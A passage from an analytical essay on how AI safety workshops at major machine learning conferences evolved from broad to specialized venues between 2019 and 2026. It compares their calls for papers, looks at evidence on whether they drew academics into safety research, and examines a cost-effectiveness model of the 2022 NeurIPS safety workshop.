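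The organizers did not answer the objection directly, but their plans for 2024 partly addressed it. They promised dialogue rather than agreement and scheduled a panel on whether it is socially responsible to keep pursuing artificial general intelligence (AI with broad, human-level abilities). Foerster moderated. The panelists were Yoshua Bengio, who had warned publicly about extinction; Jeff Clune, who studies open-ended learning; and Margaret Mitchell, who had co-written "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 critique of ever-larger language models that SoLaR's call cites.

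This was a good question for such a panel because it raised the disagreement that the calls had avoided, but it could not settle the dispute over priorities. Someone who fears losing control of AI and someone who thinks large models waste energy and reproduce prejudice could both say that companies should stop, but they would still disagree about which research to fund next.

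## The view that each safety problem needs its own workshop (2023 to 2026)

While SoLaR's organizers were trying to bring ethics and safety researchers together, others were starting workshops on single problems. By July 2026, ICML attendees could spend a whole day on what happens inside neural networks, on tools for regulators, on whose values an AI system should follow, or on the security of AI agents. Hardly any of the organizers defended specialization as a principle. Most argued only that researchers in their own subject had nowhere to meet, but their calls for papers and choice of reviewers give a fair idea of the broader case for specialized workshops.

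### The case for a narrow subject

The most practical reason for separate workshops is peer review. A workshop on all of AI safety may receive papers on privacy, robots and liability law, and a reviewer who can spot mistakes in one of these subjects may miss them in another. If the subject is narrow, authors can review each other's papers. In August 2025, the organizers of the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2025) asked for reviewers who had written a paper on the subject. The organizers of "Safe Generative AI", a much broader workshop the year before, invited anyone interested to fill in a sign-up form (NeurIPS, 2024).

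A workshop on a narrow topic may still have inexperienced reviewers. According to ICLR (2026), the organizers of "Agents in the Wild", a workshop on the safety of AI agents, wanted reviewers who knew the subject but did not require reviewing experience.

Newcomers may also find a narrow call easier to act on. The organizers of "Failure Modes in Agentic AI", a 2026 ICML workshop, asked for a precise definition of a failure, its smallest reproducible trigger, a test for comparing systems, and a verifiable fix. A doctoral student could start on that without first deciding what AI safety is, but with such a clear task, the student may never ask whether the failure matters much.

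Specialists also don't need to agree on a label. The organizers of earlier workshops had worked hard on umbrella terms such as "trustworthy" and "socially responsible", which critics called vague. Two people who study the inside of a language model can work together even if one fears human extinction and the other thinks the idea is absurd. In their abstract for ICML 2026, the organizers of the interpretability workshop gave both safety and scientific curiosity as reasons to understand neural networks. They could therefore attract people who would never go to a safety workshop.

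Narrower terms can be ambiguous too. ICLR's 2026 workshop "Representational Alignment" was about how similarly brains and artificial networks represent the world, and had little to do with making AI pursue what people intend. According to ICLR, the workshop's organizers counted 688 papers on the topic among that year's ICLR submissions.

### Three broad workshops in 2024

Broad workshops continued for a time alongside specialized ones. "Next Generation of AI Safety" met at ICML in Vienna on 26 July 2024. ICML (2024) lists nine organizers, including Aleksander Madry, Shibani Santurkar, Alex Beutel and Tatsunori Hashimoto. They asked what the next frontier in AI safety would look like, how to evaluate it, and how to build strong safeguards for future systems. They suggested methods ranging from synthetic data to content moderation and new ways of training models (ICML, 2024). Contributors included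 Stuart Russell and Anca Dragan, who work on alignment. Dragan had helped organize "Aligned Artificial Intelligence" in 2017.

NeurIPS hosted two more workshops that December. Salim, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Announcing the NeurIPS 2024 Workshops*, listed both among the 56 they had chosen from 204 proposals. Almost any safety paper about a recent model would have qualified for one of them, "Safe Generative AI". Its organizers called for papers on harmful or biased content, attacks, privacy, fairness, ethics and unfamiliar data, among other subjects. Liu (2024), in *Neurips safe generative AI workshop*, advertised it to a machine learning mailing list as covering safety in language models, multimodal models, reinforcement learning and generative models.

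The NeurIPS workshop "Towards Safe & Trustworthy Agents" was already narrower, dealing only with AI agents, but it covered many kinds of problem. Its six organizers were Alexander Pan, Kimin Lee, Karthik Narasimhan, Isabelle Barrass, Bo Li and Dawn Song. Li and Song had run most of the early workshops on trustworthy machine learning. Several contributors later organized workshops themselves. Lisa Soder, who co-authored two papers at the agents workshop, organized one on AI governance, and Zhijing Jin and Rada Mihalcea organized "Trustworthy AI for Good".

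None of the three workshops returned under its own name at NeurIPS in 2025 or at any of the three conferences in 2026. Song again helped organize a workshop on agents, but it had a new title and no stated link to the 2024 workshop.

### Four subjects that came back

Four narrower workshops have become series. NeurIPS has accepted the last one in the table, which is due to take place in Sydney on 11 or 12 December.

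| Series | Editions |
|---|---|
| Mechanistic Interpretability | ICML 2024, NeurIPS 2025, ICML 2026 |
| Pluralistic Alignment | NeurIPS 2024, ICML 2026 |
| Technical AI Governance | ICML 2025, ICML 2026 |
| Agents in the Wild | ICLR 2026, ICML 2026, NeurIPS 2026 |

#### Mechanistic Interpretability

Mechanistic interpretability studies the calculations inside a neural network to explain how it produces its outputs. A researcher might look for the part of a language model that represents whether a statement is true, then alter that part and see whether the model's answers change.

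The announcement *Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop Happening at ICML 2024* (2024) described the event as the first academic workshop on the subject and a "lagging indicator" of the field's growing legitimacy. On that view, researchers had built the field before they had a workshop, so the workshop's later growth doesn't show that it created interest in the field.

The organizers kept the topic narrow but accepted many kinds of work. In 2024 they welcomed any work that would bring researchers closer to a principled understanding of a model's internals, including software, datasets, negative results and position papers. In 2025 they defined the subject as using a network's internal states to understand it, and again promised to take an "expansive view" of what would help.

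NeurIPS lists twelve organizers for the second edition, which met in San Diego on 7 December 2025. They included Neel Nanda, Martin Wattenberg, Sarah Wiegreffe, Fazl Barez and Kayo Yin, who had also helped organize SoLaR in 2024. More than 600 people attended, about six times as many as attended the 2019 workshop "Safe Machine Learning", which covered safety as a whole.

Andrew Lee, one of the twelve, organized the third edition in Seoul on 10 July 2026 with Iván Arcuschin Moreno and others. They planned the day around a dispute between ambitious and pragmatic approaches. Roughly, ambitious researchers want a full account of how a network works, while pragmatic ones would settle for a partial understanding that helps with a specific task. According to ICML, the organizers of "Actionable Interpretability", held at the conference a year earlier, had raised a similar issue when they complained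 that findings about models' internals had rarely influenced real-world AI development.

Even a specialized subject like interpretability can split further. "CogInterp", a workshop that used methods from cognitive science to study how models process information, met on the same day at the same conference as the second Mechanistic Interpretability workshop. For 2026, NeurIPS accepted four workshops with "interpretation" or "interpretability" in their titles, but none from the Mechanistic Interpretability series. Three, in Sydney, cover the behaviour of agents, scientific discovery, and rigorous foundations for understanding language models. The fourth, in Atlanta, is on finding new knowledge inside AI models.

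#### Pluralistic Alignment

Research on pluralistic alignment concerns how AI systems should behave when the people they serve have conflicting values. The paper on voting rules at the first SoLaR workshop dealt with one such case, in which a majority overrides a minority.

NeurIPS hosted the first Pluralistic Alignment workshop in December 2024, on the same weekend as SoLaR's second workshop. Two of SoLaR's organizers that year, Liwei Jiang and Maarten Sap, also helped organize the second Pluralistic Alignment workshop, held in Seoul on 11 July 2026. The other seven organizers were JinYeong Bak, Yohan Jo, Ruyuan Wan, Dongyeop Kang, Taylor Sorensen, Kshitish Ghate and Amy Zhang.

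The organizers argued that existing methods fail to capture the range of values in a diverse society. Their topics included how to collect people's preferences, how to train a system for several groups at once, and how to design the way people work with it. They wanted to borrow methods that existing institutions use to deal with disagreement, such as ways of governing and building consensus. They invited political philosophers and social scientists along with safety researchers.

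This workshop kept much of SoLaR's mixture of disciplines but focused on one problem. A philosopher and an engineer who disagree about whether bias or extinction deserves more money may still both have useful ideas about what a chatbot should do when its users disagree about euthanasia. SoLaR doesn't seem to have had a 2026 edition, while the narrower workshop returned.

#### Technical AI Governance

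Technical AI governance is research on the tools people need to govern AI, such as tests of what a model can do, safeguards, and controls on who can access it. For instance, a law against releasing dangerous models is of little use if inspectors cannot reliably tell which models are dangerous.

The first workshop took place at ICML in Vancouver on 19 July 2025. TAIG @ ICML's *Technical AI Governance @ICML 2025* (2025) reports 225 people at the social event that evening. The organizers also invited people who had not attended the workshop, so this figure does not measure workshop attendance.

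Soder and Kevin Wei were among the organizers of the second edition, in Seoul on 10 July 2026, and they added "Research" to the title. In their proposal they wrote that the field "lacks a consistent, dedicated venue for sharing research". A workshop can only partly meet that need, because its organizers have to get it accepted again every year. Neu and Paquette, who chose ICML's workshops for 2026, sometimes had to decide between a returning group and a new group proposing a workshop on the same topic. They had no fixed rule for such cases.

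#### Agents in the Wild

An AI agent is a system that takes actions, such as booking a trip or running code, instead of only answering questions. Some of its mistakes can't be undone, and an attacker who takes control of it may gain whatever access its user gave it.

"Agents in the Wild: Safety, Security, and Beyond" first met at ICLR in Rio de Janeiro on 26 April 2026. ICLR's *Agents in the Wild* lists the organizers as Song, Chenguang Wang, Nicholas Crispino, Ruoxi Jia, Kyle Montgomery, Yujin Potter, Vincent Siu and Zhun Wang. They called it the first dedicated venue for the safety, security and trustworthiness of agents in the wild. That claim is hard to accept unless "in the wild" narrows it considerably, since Song had helped organize "Towards Safe & Trustworthy Agents" sixteen months earlier.

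The subject grew out of security research as much as alignment research. Bo Li, a security researcher, sat on the panel about the future of safe agents, according to ICLR's *The Future of Safe and Secure Agents* (2026). Yizhou Sun was on the same panel and became an organizer of the next edition.

That edition met at ICML in Seoul on 11 July, less than three months later. Chenguang Wang, Montgomery and Zhun Wang returned, with five new colleagues, but Song did not. The organizers argued in *The Second Workshop on Agents in the Wild* that the situation had become more urgent because new agents such as OpenClaw allowed online communities made up only of agents, with little human oversight. They were particularly concerned about what happens when many agents coordinate.

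They also reported that the first workshop had received 235 submissions, and 235 is a lot for a new workshop. They "anticipated 800 attendees". The attendance figure is a forecast, so they probably wrote their proposal before the first workshop took place.

*The Third Workshop on Agents in the Wild*, planned for NeurIPS in Sydney, focuses on agents with outside tools and lasting memory. In their abstract, the organizers describe the risks as "no longer hypothetical" and hope to attract policy researchers as well as people from AI, security and computer systems. If the workshop goes ahead, the series will have had three editions in less than eight months.

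The day after the Rio workshop, ICLR hosted another on a similar subject, "Agentic AI in the Wild: From Hallucinations to Reliable Autonomy", run by a different group that included Sharon Li, a panelist at the 2022 safety workshop. ICLR's chairs had tried to avoid heavy repetition of topics, speakers and organizers when they accepted 40 of 135 valid proposals, according to ICLR (2026). Repetition was an even bigger problem for ICML's chairs, who received 247 proposals. At least 60 of these, about a quarter, had some version of "agentic AI" in the title, and many of those overlapped in their aims and even in their invited speakers.

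### Narrow workshops without a long series

Many specialized workshops have met only once or twice. An early one, on multi-agent security, was held at NeurIPS in 2023. According to NeurIPS, its organizers wanted to connect researchers in computer security, AI capabilities, safety and policy, who they believed had few places to share what they knew. They considered attacks and failures that arise when many AI systems interact, about three years before "Agents in the Wild" described coordination between agents as an emerging risk.

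"Red Teaming GenAI: What Can We Learn from Adversaries?" met at NeurIPS in 2024 and was not on the programme in 2025 or 2026. "Regulatable ML", on the gap between machine learning research and regulation, ran in 2024 and 2025 but is not on the list for 2026. Its organizers in 2025 included Himabindu Lakkaraju, who had been on the 2019 ICLR panel about overlaps between safety problems. Regulation is close to technical AI governance, so in 2025 two groups ran separate workshops on similar gaps, at different conferences five months apart.

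Biosecurity is the best example of a subject that needs its own experts. The workshop "Biosecurity Safeguards for Generative AI" met at NeurIPS in San Diego on 6 December 2025. Its organizers, who included Mengdi Wang of Princeton and Le Cong of Stanford, worried that people could use protein-design and drug-design tools to create new pathogens and toxins, and believed that most of these tools had no built-in safeguards. According to NeurIPS's *Biosecurity Safeguards for Generative AI* (2025), they wanted to build protections into the tools and develop tests that predict the risks. One short talk was on ABC-Bench, a test of what AI agents can do in biology.

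The speakers included Yoshua Bengio and the geneticist George Church. A general safety workshop could have invited the same people, but it would have had trouble filling a day with researchers who could judge whether a filter would stop someone from designing a toxin. Even so, the workshop isn't on the 2026 list.

Another NeurIPS workshop on the same day was about protecting language models themselves. Its organizers divided the problem into five parts: how to stop people from copying a model, retraining it for harmful purposes, compressing it, editing its knowledge, or using it without permission. NeurIPS describes this as a matter of security, but preventing copying mainly protects the developer's property, while harmful retraining can endanger the public. The workshop combined these aims because a model that resists changes and copying could serve both.

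NeurIPS has accepted a "Workshop on Child Safety in AI", scheduled for 12 or 13 December 2026 in Atlanta. None of the eleven problems in the "Safe Machine Learning" call was specific to children. A researcher could have submitted work on the subject under fairness or privacy, but would probably have met few others who studied it.

So workshops on narrow subjects haven't always lasted, and a broad one, "Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models", reached a second edition at ICML in 2025.

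### Problems that cross the boundaries

The main objection to specialization is that it splits the field and leaves general questions without a venue. Suppose a company records everything its AI agent does so that people can catch the agent misbehaving. This may look like a sensible precaution at a workshop on agents, but someone at a workshop on privacy would point out that the records contain users' private messages. Neither group can settle how much privacy to give up for better oversight if its members only meet each other.

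Other questions don't fit a workshop on any single safety problem but still have to be answered, such as whether the next grant should go to interpretability or biosecurity, and whether a system is safe if each of its parts passed a safety test. At "Safe Machine Learning" in 2019, panelists saw a connection between adversarial examples and reward hacking partly because experts on both were in the room.

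The timetable makes it difficult for specialists to visit each other's workshops. On 10 July 2026 ICML held "Mechanistic Interpretability", "Technical AI Governance Research", "Failure Modes in Agentic AI" and "Trustworthy AI for Good" at the same time, from eight in the morning until five in the afternoon. The next day "Pluralistic Alignment", "Agents in the Wild" and the workshop in which philosophers questioned the meaning of "trustworthy" also overlapped. It will be harder still at NeurIPS 2026, which will divide its workshops among Sydney, Paris and Atlanta. The workshop on agents, for example, will be in Sydney and "Foundations of Language Model Security" will be in Paris.

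People do carry ideas from one workshop to another. Bengio gave a keynote on the safety and social impact of leading models at ResponsibleFM in Mexico City on 30 November 2025, according to NeurIPS (2025), and spoke on biosecurity in San Diego six days later. Yiyou Sun helped organize both ResponsibleFM and the second "Agents in the Wild". But ICLR's chairs discourage the same speakers and organizers from appearing at many workshops, which limits how many people can do this. Their policy gives more researchers a chance to speak but somewhat weakens the connections between subjects.

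Specialized workshops are open to outsiders too. "Pluralistic Alignment" and "Agents in the Wild" both invited people from several disciplines. But those visitors come to help with one problem and are unlikely to spend the day comparing it with others.

### Looking for a general safety workshop

If the objection is right, the recent programmes should contain no workshop on AI safety as a whole, and they nearly fit that expectation. No workshop at NeurIPS 2025 or at any of the three conferences in 2026 had AI safety in general as its declared subject. The table lists the closest equivalent in each of these programmes and in that of ICML 2025.

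| Conference | Closest workshop | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| ICML 2025 | Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models | Why large models are unreliable, and how to repair, guarantee and govern them |
| NeurIPS 2025 | ResponsibleFM | Ethical and socially responsible research on large models |
| ICLR 2026 | Principled Design for Trustworthy AI | Models designed from the start to be interpretable, robust and aligned |
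| ICML 2026 | Trustworthy AI for Good | Links between safety research, social good and policy |
| NeurIPS 2026 | Trustworthy AI for Good | Trustworthy AI beyond the individual model |

All five are broad. ICML's *The 2nd Workshop on Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2025) describes questions ranging from flawed training data to real-time monitoring and uses in health care and education. "Principled Design for Trustworthy AI" came closest to covering the technical side of safety, with topics from adversarial attacks to alignment and agents. An alignment researcher and an expert on adversarial examples could both have presented there, much as researchers from both fields had at "Safe Machine Learning".

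The objection is therefore too strong if it means that researchers on different problems no longer share any workshop. It is more convincing about priorities and the dangers of very advanced AI. In these calls, the organizers mostly asked for methods and tests, or for ways to make AI useful to society. Unlike the organizers of the 2022 safety workshop, they did not ask authors to compare dangers or explain how their work might prevent a catastrophe.

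Some questions about advanced AI came up in workshops that weren't about safety. ICLR hosted two of them on the same day as the first "Agents in the Wild". "AI with Recursive Self-Improvement" was about how to design, evaluate and govern systems that rewrite their own code or training. The "Post-AGI Science and Society Workshop" was about what science and the economy might look like after AI matches people at most tasks, including whether people would remain central to discovery. Neither abstract mentions the possibility that people could lose control of the systems. Safety researchers were at "Agents in the Wild" that day, though they would have had good reason to attend the other two workshops.

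Some organizers may have wanted a general safety workshop but had good reason to propose a narrower one. Neu and Paquette had advised proposers against a topic as broad as "AI Safety". They selected the workshops themselves, without outside reviewers, and cut a shortlist of about 70 good proposals to 44 partly on what they called "personal taste". At NeurIPS in 2024, Salim and colleagues had also turned down strong proposals on language models because there were so many. Even the organizers of "Principled Design for Trustworthy AI" explained how it differed from three earlier workshops on trust and interpretability.

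General meetings have continued outside the official programmes. The *Vienna Alignment Workshop* (2024) took place on 21 July, five days before "Next Generation of AI Safety" met in the same city. It covered robustness, interpretability, governance and evaluation, and its programme committee included Adam Gleave of FAR AI, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind and the governance researcher Robert Trager. In December 2025 researchers held a one-day *LLM Safety and Security Workshop* (2025) in Copenhagen and accepted posters only for work that had already been through one of a long list of conferences, journals or related workshops.

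Such meetings give people who already work on safety a place to discuss the whole field. They are less likely to attract a machine learning researcher who is at ICML for another reason and has an hour free. The organizers of TAIS 2024, a separate conference on technical AI safety, tried to address this by appealing directly to artificial life researchers who would not otherwise have thought of submitting. According to *Last call for submissions for TAIS 2024* (2024), a sponsor also provided money for authors' travel and accommodation.

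## Whether the calls for papers drew academics into safety research

Some organizers hoped that their workshops would bring new people into safety research. The calls for papers may have led some researchers to study problems they would otherwise have ignored, or they may mostly have given people another place to present work they were already doing, under the heading of safety. Crowded poster sessions and lists of accepted papers can't settle the question, because they don't show what the same people would have worked on without the workshops.

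Some organizers had aims that didn't depend on academics changing their research. According to ICLR, the organizers of "Safe Machine Learning" wanted to make the conference's audience more aware that "positive impact does not come for free", and to give researchers who were already concerned a place to talk. Whether academics changed their research mattered more to the organizers of the 2022 safety workshop, because they paid authors to connect their work to existential risk.

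### Five calls compared

The terms of submission determine how much work a newcomer has to do before taking part. The table compares five calls, and its last column shows the number of days from the final deadline to the decision date organizers promised.

| Workshop | Length without references | Papers under review elsewhere | Position or policy papers | Prizes | Days for review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
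| Safe Machine Learning (ICLR 2019) | 4 pages recommended, 8 at most | Allowed | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | 21 |
| Trustworthy and Socially Responsible Machine Learning (NeurIPS 2022) | 6 pages, as a soft limit | Allowed | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | 18 |
| SoLaR (NeurIPS 2024) | 5 pages | Allowed | Welcome in both tracks | Not mentioned | 25 |
| ResponsibleFM (NeurIPS 2025) | 9 pages | Allowed | Work from other disciplines welcome | Two paper awards | 4 |
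| Principled Design for Trustworthy AI (ICLR 2026) | 4 or 9 pages | Allowed unless an archival venue has accepted them | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | 26 |

A four-page limit helps researchers who don't yet have a paper, because they can spend a few weeks on an idea, report one experiment and find out whether anyone in safety is interested. But it leaves little room for the extra experiments that would show whether the result holds up. A nine-page limit mainly helps people who have already finished a paper, because it matches the limit for the NeurIPS main track and lets them submit a conference paper without cutting it. According to ICLR, the 2026 organizers offered both lengths.

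All five groups of organizers accepted papers that another venue was still reviewing. In 2024 SoLaR also let authors use either the NeurIPS or the ICLR template, which saved them from reformatting. The organizers of "Trustworthy and Socially Responsible Machine Learning" also accepted papers that partly overlapped with their authors' recent publications, but not papers presented at machine learning conferences. Terms like these let academics submit with almost no extra work, but two sets of reviewers may review the same manuscript.

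Accepting position and policy papers opens a workshop to people who don't run experiments. SoLaR was the only one of the five workshops to invite such papers explicitly. They are harder to judge because a reviewer can't check an argument about liability, for example, against a benchmark. This is one reason to give them separate reviewers, as SoLaR did. Its organizers also encouraged every author to add a "Social Impacts Statement" about the wider consequences of the work. Writing one might lead some engineers to think seriously about those consequences for the first time, while others might just write boilerplate.

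Organizers of other workshops have occasionally offered prizes, which increase the reward for submitting a paper but don't reduce the work of writing one. The $100,000 in prizes that the ML Safety Newsletter advertised for the 2022 safety workshop averaged less than $1,000 per accepted paper. That gives researchers a good reason to submit a finished paper, but little reason to start a project that will take months.

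Fast review is the most doubtful of these conveniences. ResponsibleFM's *Socially Responsible and Trustworthy Foundation Models* (2025) gives a submission deadline of 3 November and a decision date of 7 November. Authors could submit less than four weeks before the workshop and learn within days whether to book a flight. NeurIPS (2022) had advised organizers to plan for three reviews per paper and to give no reviewer more than three papers. A reviewer with four days to read three nine-page papers can tell whether the papers are on topic and roughly sensible, but will struggle to check a proof or go through the code.

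Three of the nine papers that the ResponsibleFM organizers chose for talks had an organizer among their authors. This suggests that some of the most prominent places went to people who were already working in the field. It doesn't show favouritism, because people who organize a workshop tend to be active in its subject.

### Signs that existing work got a new label

The mix of papers in 2019 fits the sceptic's account well. By Krakovna's count, the "Safe Machine Learning" workshop accepted 14 papers on adversarial examples and only 5 on long-term safety. Many researchers were already studying adversarial examples, so they probably didn't need a safety workshop to persuade them to write about the subject. They could present their work as safety research without changing what they studied.

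Similar papers still appear. The posters at "Principled Design for Trustworthy AI" included one on interpretable traffic forecasts and one on object detection by tensor decomposition. The traffic paper was on topic, since the organizers had listed interpretability, but a workshop on trustworthy AI is unlikely to be the reason its authors took up traffic forecasting.

The wider literature suggests the same, at least for the earlier years. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of AI safety research, found that a significant portion of the papers were about safe reinforcement learning, with "robust", "control" and "explore" among their most distinctive terms. Engineers had worried about keeping controllers within safe limits long before the first AI safety workshop. The finding comes from a word cloud, so it is only a rough guide to the papers' topics.

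Relabelling explains less of the growth in safety papers after 2022. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used language models to classify 69,290 main-track papers from ten conferences, including NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020, or 0.5% of that year's papers, to 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4%. Silva put general work on robustness and explanation in a separate class, so old-style papers on adversarial examples can't account for the whole increase.

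It is also hard to credit the calls for papers with the increase. Safety papers rose from 160 in 2023 to 580 in 2024, the sharpest change in the period, but organizers had been offering much the same terms since 2019. ChatGPT, released at the end of 2022, is a more obvious cause, because it gave laboratories a new kind of system to study and made its failures widely known. The 2022 workshop may have contributed, since a lag of a year or two is plausible. But even if each of its hundred or so papers had led to one extra main-track paper in 2024, that would account for only about a quarter of the 420 added that year.

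Silva's method also gives a hint of how often authors mention safety only in passing. A first screening found 3,172 papers that appeared to be about safety. A second, closer reading kept only those for which safety was a main goal or an equal one. It removed 31% of the safety papers, compared with 19% of the papers on ethics. Some of the removed papers had been included by mistake, since Silva set the first screening to keep doubtful cases. A second language model agreed with the closer reading only 85% of the time. Both stages relied on titles and abstracts, which are the easiest parts of a paper to rewrite for a new audience.

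The new papers were mostly on subjects close to academics' existing skills. Interpretability, red teaming and alignment training made up 72% of the safety papers Silva found. Only 28 papers, or 1.3%, were mainly about control (keeping a possibly untrustworthy system from doing harm), scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological risks. Silva gave each paper a single main topic, which hides some overlap. Even so, the organizers of the 2022 workshop may have hoped to move academics toward the dangers they considered most neglected, but few academics had published main-track papers on those dangers by 2025.

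Red teaming doesn't fit neatly as either a move into safety research or a new label for existing work. A researcher who once searched for pixel changes that fool an image classifier can use much of the same mathematics to search for prompts that break a chatbot's restrictions. The researcher is applying familiar ways of thinking to a new problem, and whether this counts as joining the field depends on whether those ways of thinking are what the field needs.

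### Signs that people changed direction

A few researchers did move toward safety topics. Florian Tramèr helped organize workshops on security and trust in 2019 and 2020, and in 2023 he co-wrote a paper for SoLaR on how to check systems that outperform people. Sharon Li, known for her work on detecting unfamiliar inputs, was on the panel at the 2022 safety workshop. In 2025, ResponsibleFM included talks on two of her papers, one of them about training language models with human feedback. But both researchers were already organizing or speaking at such workshops, so they didn't need a call for papers to draw them in. Language models also became central to much of machine learning during those years, which may explain the change in their work.

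A more informative measure would be whether ordinary authors came back. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, collected 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Of the 20,690 people who wrote them, only 4,564 (22%) had written at least two. Among the 9,634 authors whose papers were purely about safety, 1,233 (13%) had written at least two. The share for pure ethics was 14%, so authors were no more likely to return to safety than to ethics.

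These figures probably understate people's commitment. Someone who published a first safety paper in 2025 had no time to publish a second, and Roytburg and Miller had no papers from NeurIPS or ICML for that year. They also left out non-archival workshop papers, so an author with one conference paper and three workshop papers counts as having written one. A researcher whose second paper touches on both safety and ethics is no longer in the "pure" group. Still, most authors in the safety literature have appeared in it only once.

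Interviews give a better idea of what might draw researchers in. In February and March 2022, several months before the call for the NeurIPS safety workshop closed, an interviewer spoke to 97 AI researchers about risks from advanced AI. All but five were drawn from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML in 2021. About three quarters had heard of AI safety, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment. Of the 55 who answered about working on alignment themselves, 13 were potentially interested. Nearly all of those 13 said they would first need to learn more, or would need a specific research question or some incentive.

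It was reasonable to hope that the calls for papers would help draw academics into safety research. The eleven problems in the "Safe Machine Learning" call came with questions that a doctoral student could begin to work on, and the 2022 prizes were an incentive. Many of the researchers who weren't interested in safety research had other priorities or thought their skills were a poor fit, and a workshop that was easy to enter might suit them better than an appeal to change careers.

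The same interviews suggest that the effect would be small. Five or six months later, 51% of participants said the conversation had a lasting effect on their beliefs, but only 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. Participants had a long private conversation with someone who could answer their objections, whereas most people who see a call for papers spend a minute on it. The 15% is also self-reported, and the new action could be anything from starting a project to reading an article.

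None of the organizers discussed here appears to have published a survey of what participants worked on before and after a workshop, though they could have asked their own authors similar questions.

### An estimate for the 2022 workshop

The most detailed attempt to quantify recruitment is a 2023 model that the Center for AI Safety commissioned to compare its programmes, including the December 2022 NeurIPS safety workshop. The modellers measured benefit in quality-adjusted research years (QARYs). One QARY is a year of full-time work (2,000 hours) done now by a research scientist of average ability, at peak productivity, on a subject as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness.

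In QARY terms, a paper on adversarial examples already has a relevance of 1, whether or not its author calls it safety research, so relabelling it adds no QARYs. A workshop adds QARYs only if participants later do more relevant research than they would have done without it.

For each participant, the modellers multiplied several factors and added up the result over 60 years:

QARYs = scientist-equivalence × ability × ∫ (labour × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of staying in AI) dt

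Scientist-equivalence is the weight given to a person's job. The modellers integrated from year 0 to year 60, once with the programme and once without it. The benefit is the difference between the two totals, and the cost-effectiveness is that benefit divided by the cost in millions of dollars.

Their simplest example is a programme with 100 identical researchers and a budget of $100,000. Without the programme, each would work on something irrelevant to safety, but with it, each person's research has a relevance of 0.01 for the next 60 years. Every other factor is 1. Each researcher therefore adds 0.01 × 60 = 0.6 QARYs, and all 100 add 60. On a budget of $100,000, that is 600 QARYs per $1 million.

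For the real workshop, the modellers began with the same 0.6 QARYs per person and then replaced the simple assumptions one group at a time. Their starting total of 340 QARYs implies about 570 participants.

| Assumptions included so far | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Cost and number of participants | 340 | 3,100 |
| Participants' jobs | 710 | 6,500 |
| Ability and research interests | 5,200 | 47,000 |
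| Productivity, leaving AI, and time discount | 360 | 3,300 |

They then compare the workshop with other ways to spend the money, including a hypothetical cheaper workshop and two hypothetical grants that would pay someone ten times as able as the average researcher to work on trojans.

| Programme | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS safety workshop | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
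| The same workshop with $75,000 less in prizes | $35,000 | 250 | 7,000 |
| NeurIPS safety social | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| Trojan detection contest | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| One year's grant to a talented scientist | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Five years' grant to a talented doctoral student | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |

On these figures, the workshop was nearly twenty times as cost-effective as hiring the scientist, because it cost only about $200 per participant. The prizes were less cost-effective. The last $75,000 of prize money bought 110 QARYs, or about 1,500 per $1 million, roughly a fifth of the rate for the cheaper workshop.

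The social was an informal meeting at the same conference. Krueger, Lummis and Clymer (2022), in *ML Safety NeurIPS Social*, invited people who were interested in safety or already working on it to meet and discuss topics such as governance and interpretability. The social looks far better than the workshop per dollar, mainly because it cost about $15 per person, but the modellers warned that a social can't grow the way a workshop can. Many attendees were presumably safety researchers already, who may find collaborators at a social but can't be recruited into the field.

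### The assumptions that carry the result

A professor counts as ten scientists in the model, while an engineer or a doctoral student counts as a tenth of one. Weighting participants by job doubled the workshop's total, because professors made up a large share of the expected participants. The weight given to professors is defensible, since a professor who changes direction may take a whole research group along, but professors also have the most invested in their present subjects. For the trojan contest, the modellers assumed that professors would shift the same small share of their research as doctoral students, which seems generous.

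The time discount has a larger effect. The modellers valued research 20% less for each year it lies in the future, so 60 years of steady work counts as only about four and a half years of work today. Together with adjustments for productivity and departures from AI, the discount cut the workshop's total by a factor of 14.

They chose a 20% annual discount because early researchers can shape a young field. They reasoned that interpretability might have had 20% more researchers by 2023 if it had started a year sooner. With this discount, a year of work in December 2026 is worth 41% of a year in December 2022. It is also reasonable to value later work more, because some safety research has to wait for more advanced systems. For example, researchers can now measure reward hacking in leading models instead of in small simulations. The discount makes little difference to the ranking of the workshop,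 the social and the contest, because it reduces the value of all three by about the same proportion.

The crucial assumption about recruitment is how much participants' interests shifted. Like the sceptic, the modellers didn't expect authors to do significantly more relevant research than usual while preparing their workshop papers. They expected the benefit to come in the years afterward, when the average participant's research would become more relevant by about 0.05 to 0.1.

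That is a very small average change, and it could also come from a few people changing subject completely. If one participant in a hundred moves from irrelevant work to a subject with a relevance of 10, the average rises by 0.1. With 570 participants of equal weight, about three to six such people would account for the workshop's whole benefit.

Nobody had counted the academics drawn into safety research. The modellers asked practitioners with direct experience of the programmes what participants had been working on and how the programme might have changed it, then adjusted the answers to make them consistent. They multiplied the results by the Center's own estimate of each subject's relevance. People who know a programme well may be the best people available to guess its effects, but they also have reason to think it worked.

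The benefit is proportional to this guess. If the true shift was a tenth as large, the workshop produced 36 QARYs, or about 330 per $1 million, which is still more than the grant to the scientist. If it was a hundredth as large, the workshop produced about 33 per $1 million, slightly less than the grant to the doctoral student. The modellers acknowledged that two plausible views about relevance could lead to results that differ by a factor of more than a thousand.

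They also counted participants loosely. Following one complete presentation counted as attending the workshop, and staying for five minutes counted as attending the social.

### The critics and the reply

When the modellers published their results on an online forum, one reader checked the code for the social. It implied that the event made the average attendee's research 25% more relevant, raising the figure from 0.206 to 0.2574, and that each person contributed about half a QARY. The reader found this surprising for a single social event and asked where the number came from. The reader also suspected an inconsistency, because the code seemed to divide by 400 attendees in one place and use an average of about 312 in another. The reader wasn't sure they had understood the code, and allowed that the modellers might know of a valuable collaboration that began at the social.

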